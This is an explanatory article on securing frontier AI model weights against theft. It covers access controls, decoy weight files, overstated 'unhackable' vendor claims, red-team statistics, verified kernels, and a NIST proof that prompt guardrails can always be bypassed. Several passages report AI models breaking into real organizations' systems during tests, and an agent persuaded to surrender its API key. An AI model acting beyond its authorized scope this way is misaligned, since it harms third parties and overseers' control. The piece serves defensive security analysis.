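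The August report lists ten controls on the weights, according to rud.is. Several are familiar, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, and allowlisting. Others limit what a thief can do with a stolen administrator account. Suppose a thief copies the session of an employee who manages Anthropic's cloud storage. The stolen session soon stops working because privileged users have to prove their identity again every hour. The network also rejects sensitive operations from locations Anthropic hasn't approved, and another rule allows only authorized devices. The thief would probably have to work through the employee's own computer, where Anthropic's monitoring is more likely to detect the intrusion.

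The defences Anthropic lists are strong on paper, but the company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls in the public version and didn't indicate which six. A caveat could be anything from a harmless technicality to some old servers not yet enforcing the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details, since publishing them might help a thief, but outside readers can't tell from the list how well more than half of the controls work.

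Anthropic had listed many of its plans in October 2024, in a description it called non-binding. It intended to have outside red teams simulate insider threats and compromised suppliers, which are close to the two weaknesses that later became public. It also planned to place fake weight files in its systems. No employee has a reason to open such a file, so any attempt to copy one is a clear sign of an intruder or a dishonest insider. Ordinary alarms are harder to interpret because hundreds of researchers read real weights for their work. Results from these decoys would be some of the best evidence of how often people try to steal weights, but a company that published them would also tell thieves that the decoys work.

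The August report gives three reasons to expect protection to become harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, which gives attackers better tools. And as the company blocks other ways to obtain its models' abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The third reason applies to fewer attackers than the other two. A company that buys Claude's answers through a proxy service would still be unable to break into a guarded data center if the proxy closed. But the reason could apply to a state that had been content to let its companies distill American models and could order a theft if distillation stopped working.

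### Has anyone stolen a leading developer's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The incidents of 2026 don't appear to have changed this for the leading developers' closed models. The earlier leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model came from people who had received the files legitimately. The Fireworks breaches may have exposed some weights, but Fireworks mostly runs openly available models for other companies. Nobody has said that the breaches exposed a leading developer's closed model.

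An earlier attack may have involved model weights. In April 2025, TIME's *Exclusive Report* described a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. During a year of research, they spoke to national security officials and data center operators, and learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The published account doesn't name the company or specify what the attackers took, which could have been weights, code or chip designs. This secondhand information doesn't confirm a theft of weights, but it is a reason to doubt that the public record is complete.

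Before such a theft becomes public, the victim has to notice it, which is difficult because the original file stays where it was. Companies can miss serious events for months. In April 2026 Anthropic's models began breaking into real organizations' systems during the company's own tests, and it didn't find out for about three months. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the company began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic could have read the transcripts of its tests at any time, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to leave no record.

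The victim then has to find out what the thief took, and Fireworks' first bulletin shows how wrong an early answer can be. Finally, somebody has to tell the public. Anthropic disclosed the contractors' access to Mythos Preview about four months after it happened, without pressure from customers who had lost data. A company that lost its flagship model would have to weigh openness against the damage to its reputation, and investigators might ask it to stay silent to avoid alerting the thief. California's SB 53 wouldn't require it to report a theft that harmed nobody.

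The lack of any publicly known theft of a leading closed model is fairly good evidence that criminal groups and amateurs haven't yet stolen one. A criminal group needs to make money from the weights by extorting the company, selling them or offering access to the model, and each of these risks exposing the theft. An amateur might post them online for the attention. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence about states, because a state can run the model in a closed facility for years without telling anyone.

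Suppose somebody initially believes there is a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) that a thief has taken a leading developer's weights. If nine out of ten such thefts become public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 4 percent (0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7)). If only one in ten becomes public, as may be true of thefts by states, the estimate should fall to about 28 percent. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say with confidence how many state thefts come to light.

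## Why are claims of "unhackable" AI infrastructure usually overstated?

A company that calls its systems unhackable is claiming that no attacker can break in by any method, now or in the future, and nobody can fully test that. No leading AI developer appears to make this claim about its own weights. Anthropic says that its security claims exclude some attacks by states, and even RAND's definition of SL5 stops short of a guarantee. The strongest wording comes from companies that sell protection to AI developers and their customers.

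### What companies say about protecting weights

Most of these claims concern TEEs, the hardware areas that should hide data from whoever runs the server. The makers of eCora claim, on what appears to be a test website, that weights inside their product are "physically impossible to extract, even with root access to the host" (full control of its operating system). Fortanix, a security company that works with Nvidia, says its product addresses the problem of running models on customers' premises while "keeping model IP completely protected". Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers "the assurance that data and models remain secure, compliant, and uncompromised". It says customers only have to choose what to protect, and "with a few keystrokes, those workloads are secure".

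The TEE attacks of autumn 2025 contradict eCora's claim. A thief who extracts a chip's attestation key can use it to obtain the key to the weights. The word "physically" is also a poor choice, because Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attackers with physical access.

Nvidia's claim is harder to refute because the company says "secure" without specifying against whom. Further down the same page, Nvidia is more careful. It says that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself" and tells customers to check their whole setup with their own security teams. This is good advice, but it greatly qualifies the phrase "a few keystrokes".

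Other companies do name an attacker. In its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI developer Cohere says that the "operating system, hypervisor, and cloud operator cannot read" a virtual machine's memory when customers use its encrypted service. Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* similarly says that administrators with "full system privileges" can't reach the data or models. A buyer can compare these claims with a threat model. But "cloud operator" could mean an administrator using software or a technician tampering with the hardware, and the chipmakers promise protection only against the administrator.

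Leading developers sometimes describe the technology in general in absolute terms. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, on Anthropic's website, says that switching off a TEE's debugging features makes it "impossible to monitor or alter execution". This describes how a TEE should work, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about Anthropic's weights.

"Encrypted" is a weaker claim than it sounds unless the company explains when the encryption applies and who holds the key. Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* promises that a customer's data and model "stay encrypted in memory, in transit, and at rest", but doesn't specify which kind of memory. The CloakLM researchers pointed out that Nvidia's data center chips hold weights unencrypted in their own memory, so the promise could be true only of a server's main memory. Google Cloud's Lugani and Narjala (2026), in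 *Verifiable, private AI*, write that the company's product "cryptographically protects data in use", without saying in that sentence which attackers it protects against.

A certificate can mislead in a similar way. ISO 27001, a widely used international standard for managing information security, lets a company choose which parts of its business to certify. An AI company that certifies its customer chat service can truthfully put the certificate on its website, even if the cluster where it trains models was left out. A buyer has to read the scope statement to find out what the certificate covers.

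*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a fairer description of services that use TEEs to hide users' data from the companies that host them. It says these services have real benefits for users' privacy and the security of weights, but don't offer true guarantees in the way that end-to-end encryption does, because users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and several other parties.

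### How two absolute claims ended

On 25 June 2018, Bitfi began selling a $120 device for storing the secret keys to cryptocurrency. It was backed by John McAfee, who had founded a well-known antivirus company. In *"Unhackable" Bitfi crypto wallet*, Munro (2018) quoted the company's description of the device as "completely un-hackable" and objected that security is a matter of degree and depends on the threat. A day later, in *Hacking the Bitfi. Part 1*, he quoted the company's statement that "our security is absolute".

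Bitfi offered $100,000 to anyone who could break into its device, but Munro noted that the offer covered only a very specific scenario. Bitfi said in its terms that the purpose was to show that such attempts were futile, not to find flaws. An unclaimed prize would have shown only that the device withstood one kind of attack.

Bitfi argued that its hardware wallet didn't store the keys, so there was nothing to steal. But the wallet had to hold a key in memory while using it. As the security blog post *Bitfi* explained, even a short time in memory makes several attacks possible, so the company needed defences against them. In a cold boot attack, for example, a thief restarts a device and reads what remains in its memory. The researcher Saleem Rashid announced on 30 August 2018 that his team had found a cold boot attack that worked, according to CryptoGlobe's *John McAfee's Bitfi Crypto Hardware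 Wallet Drops Unhackable Claim* (2018).

The same day, 66 days after sales began, Bitfi said it would remove the word "unhackable" from its website. crypto.news' *John McAfee's "Unhackable" Bitcoin Wallet Is Actually Hackable* reports that the company also admitted that researchers had found vulnerabilities and said it had hired a security manager to confirm them. The claim failed because a secret has to be readable while a machine computes with it, which is also true of model weights.

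The video-calling company Zoom had to give up a security claim even though nobody had demonstrated a theft. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in November 2020 that Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" since at least 2016. End-to-end encryption means only the people in a conversation can read it. According to the complaint, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and protected some meetings with weaker encryption than it had promised. It also told customers that it encrypted recordings as soon as meetings ended, but allegedly left some unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

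In March 2020, the news site The Intercept revealed that Zoom could in theory access encrypted meetings (Fortune, 2020). Zoom then bought an encryption start-up and introduced the first version of real end-to-end encryption in late October, shortly before the FTC announced its settlement with the company. The settlement, which the FTC made final in January 2021, bans Zoom from misrepresenting its security and requires independent assessments every two years. Zoom neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

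Zoom encrypted its calls but made a false claim about who held the keys, so a customer who checked only for encryption would have missed the problem. An AI company that says its weights are encrypted could mislead people in the same way if its cloud provider can use the key, or if the company leaves copies unencrypted for weeks before moving them to protected storage.

### Many routes and few tests

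RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights. If a company's defence against each one has a 99 percent chance of holding for a year, and the defences fail independently, the chance that all 38 hold is 0.99³⁸, or about 68 percent. That leaves about a 32 percent chance of at least one failure. For the chance that all 38 hold to reach 99 percent, each defence could fail only about once in 3,800 years.

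These figures are invented, and independence is an assumption. Several routes may depend on the same administrator account and so hold or fail together. The chance that all 38 hold would be 99 percent if they always failed together and 62 percent if no two ever failed in the same year, and the true figure for a company with these defences lies in that range. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it only brings the thief closer to the weights, so one failure needn't mean a theft. But the calculation leaves out any route that RAND's experts didn't know about.

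Layers of defence on one route make it harder to use, but a thief who can choose among 38 routes needs only one. A company can therefore describe an impressive set of defences and still be easy to steal from by a route they don't cover.

Tests can't close this gap, because there are never enough of them. If a red team fails every time it tries to steal the weights, its true success rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of attempts. At any higher rate, so many failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time, which statisticians express as 95 percent confidence. More attempts lower this limit only slowly:

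| Failed attempts in a row | Highest success rate the tests still allow, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

No company pays for 3,000 serious attempts to steal its weights. Even if one did, the calculation would work only if the attempts were independent and comparable. The company also changes its software every week, so the early attempts may have tested a system that no longer exists.

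More attempts by the same team also don't show whether a stronger attacker would fail. If a lone professional fails 300 times, a state with 1,000 specialists may still succeed on its first try. A report covering only the first few days of Cathedral's test of Anthropic, before its AI agents turned to other companies' software, would have been accurate but badly misleading.

### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

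A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. The best-known example in security is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers wrote a precise description of how the kernel should behave and then proved, with a computer checking each step, that its code matches the description for every input.

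According to seL4's developers, the proof rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it. Attackers have exploited overflows for decades. But the guarantees differ between types of processor and apply only to verified configurations, so a company that changes the kernel's code or settings can't assume that the proof still applies.

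The proof also depends on assumptions. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the hardware, the startup code, some low-level instructions and the compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) were correct. The developers later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by also checking its output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors and 1,200 lines of startup code.

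Some of these assumptions would matter a lot in an AI data center. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and an interposer on the memory bus violates that assumption. It also assumes that other devices with direct access to memory are either absent or behave correctly. An AI server has many such devices, including its GPUs, and their driver software is far larger and more complicated than seL4. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so it doesn't rule out an attacker learning a secret by measuring how long the kernel takes to do something.

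The developers argue that these assumptions aren't a failure, because a complete list of them lets people concentrate on a few small pieces instead of searching many thousands of lines of code for mistakes. They also acknowledge that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", since a faulty chip or a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory can make the software fail even if the proof is correct.

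For AI companies, proofs are most promising for small components with simple functions. The gateway that counts outgoing data or the program that decides whether to release a decryption key might be small enough to verify. A proof that the gateway never lets more than ten gigabytes a day through would be valuable because it would hold even if an intruder controlled every server behind it, though it wouldn't cover data carried out on a physical drive.

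### The NIST proof about AI guardrails

A proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, seems to point in the opposite direction and is easy to misread as showing that AI systems can't be secured. It was published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST summarized it as showing that nobody can make AI "completely unassailable using conventional security models".

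The proof concerns prompts, the text that users send to a model. In an earlier version of *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) defines security as the ability to resist attacks that make a model break its operator's rules about what it may do or reveal. He concludes that no fixed set of guardrails, such as filters that block forbidden requests, can stop every attack made through the model's main prompt interface.

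He adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain strength leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that writes out this prompt is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only a limited number of programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each writes out at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
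3. Imagine a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the guardrail confirms the statement for one prompt, and then writes out that prompt. It has to contain the number *n*, but this takes little space. If *n* is one million, it takes about 20 bits. The rest of the program stays the same length whatever *n* is.
4. If *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n* bits. If it ever wrote out a prompt, a short program would have written something that the guardrail had confirmed no short program could write. A guardrail that never confirms a falsehood can therefore never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

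The last step, from this result to real guardrails, is doubtful. The statement the guardrail can't confirm is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every request would stop every attack, but it would also make the model useless. The proof therefore supports NIST's summary less directly than the summary suggests. Experience supports it better, since researchers keep finding prompts that get past guardrails, and Vassilev cites a study in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

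Even if the proof is right, it doesn't show that weights can't be secured. A guardrail has to assess the meaning of any sentence a person might write, in any language, while a key service has to check whether one identity is on a short list and can reject everything else without harming users. Vassilev drew a similar contrast when he told NIST that previously unknown flaws in traditional software have been hard to find and exploit, often requiring the resources of a state, while human language gives attackers effectively limitless ways to hide their intent.

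The result does matter for weights when an AI agent can read them or holds a credential that gives access to them. An attacker can then try to persuade the agent to help, as somebody did when METR's agent handed over its API key. A company that takes Vassilev's conclusion seriously would deny the agent such access rather than rely on its guardrails.

Vassilev recommends that companies keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails against them and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. He aims to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. That is a reasonable goal against criminals, but RAND's warning about judging a defence by its cost also applies, because a state may already have paid for the method it needs.

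### Exaggerated claims of insecurity

People also exaggerate how weak systems are. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named his source as General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An unnamed official later gave a more limited account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. An attacker who finds a flaw may still be unable to use it, because other defences may block access to it. The NSA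 and Anthropic declined to comment.

The Economist quoted Warner's statement accurately, but social media users then turned it into news that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that it would be a mistake to read Warner's words literally and that he should have added caveats himself. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

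Security specialist Jake Williams raises a further doubt in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). He points out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there, which is the hard part for an outsider. The testers probably skipped that part by starting Mythos inside the network. His objection is fair, but it is less reassuring for a network that a spy or a compromised supplier has already entered.

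Adrian Sanabria told IANS that, based on all the evidence so far, Mythos needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws. That may have been true of Mythos in June, but in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without a person steering them. If the official's account is right, it is also serious, because agencies that guard secrets would want to know about any flaw a machine can find in hours.

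The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes only a narrow part of the story as verifiable: a powerful model quickly found weaknesses in difficult targets during a controlled test. The public doesn't know which systems the testers chose, where Mythos started, how much people helped it, or how many of the flaws it could have exploited. A buyer would need the same facts to judge an "unhackable" server. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example, just as a company selling TEEs does.

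Protection is still worthwhile even if a determined state might always get in, because locking out criminal groups greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse a stolen model. A company that can't reach SL5 can still truthfully claim to have locked out criminal groups, if it has evidence.

### How to write a claim that outsiders can check

A checkable claim specifies the asset, such as the weights of a particular model on particular servers, and the attackers it covers, including what access they start with. It also includes the test period, the exclusions, who the testers were, and what they found, including any successful attacks. It is dated so that readers can tell whether the system has changed since.

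Nvidia's "with a few keystrokes, those workloads are secure" has none of this except a vague asset. Nvidia couldn't supply most of it either, because each customer sets up its own machines. But an AI company that used Nvidia's product could replace the sentence with something like this, in which all the details are invented:

> From 1 September to 30 November 2026, Example Security, a company we paid, tried to copy the weights of one model from our servers in one data center. The testers had full administrator access to the host system and could read its design documents. In 40 attempts, they did not obtain readable weights. They found two flaws in the software that releases decryption keys. We fixed both, and the testers confirmed the fixes on 10 December. The test excluded physical access to the servers, attacks through the chipmaker or its suppliers, and copying the model through its answers.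 This statement is dated 12 December 2026 and applies only to the software versions listed with it.

Forty comparable failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 7 percent per attempt, so the company can't claim that theft by an administrator is impossible. A customer worried about dishonest technicians can see that the test didn't cover them. Someone who doubts the result can ask Example Security how different the 40 attempts were, and whether the company could have stopped the firm from publishing a bad result.

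Real statements contain some of these parts. Anthropic's security policy names the asset, the attackers and the exclusions, but it is a commitment, not a report of test results. The reported SL3 ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI lack a named tester and a defined asset. OPAQUE published the tests for its Weight Custody Manifest and an important exclusion, stolen signing keys. According to Help Net Security, two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This lets others check that the software they run matches the published code, but not that the code is free of flaws.

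Companies may object that a list of exclusions tells thieves where to attack. That risk justifies withholding the details of an unrepaired flaw, which a company could share in confidence with regulators or large customers, but it hardly justifies hiding that a test left out physical access, since Intel and AMD already publish that limit. A stronger objection is that a company that admits its exclusions may lose customers to a rival that just promises security. Penalties for false claims reduce the rival's advantage, but the FTC brought its case against Zoom at least four years after Zoom began making the claims in question.
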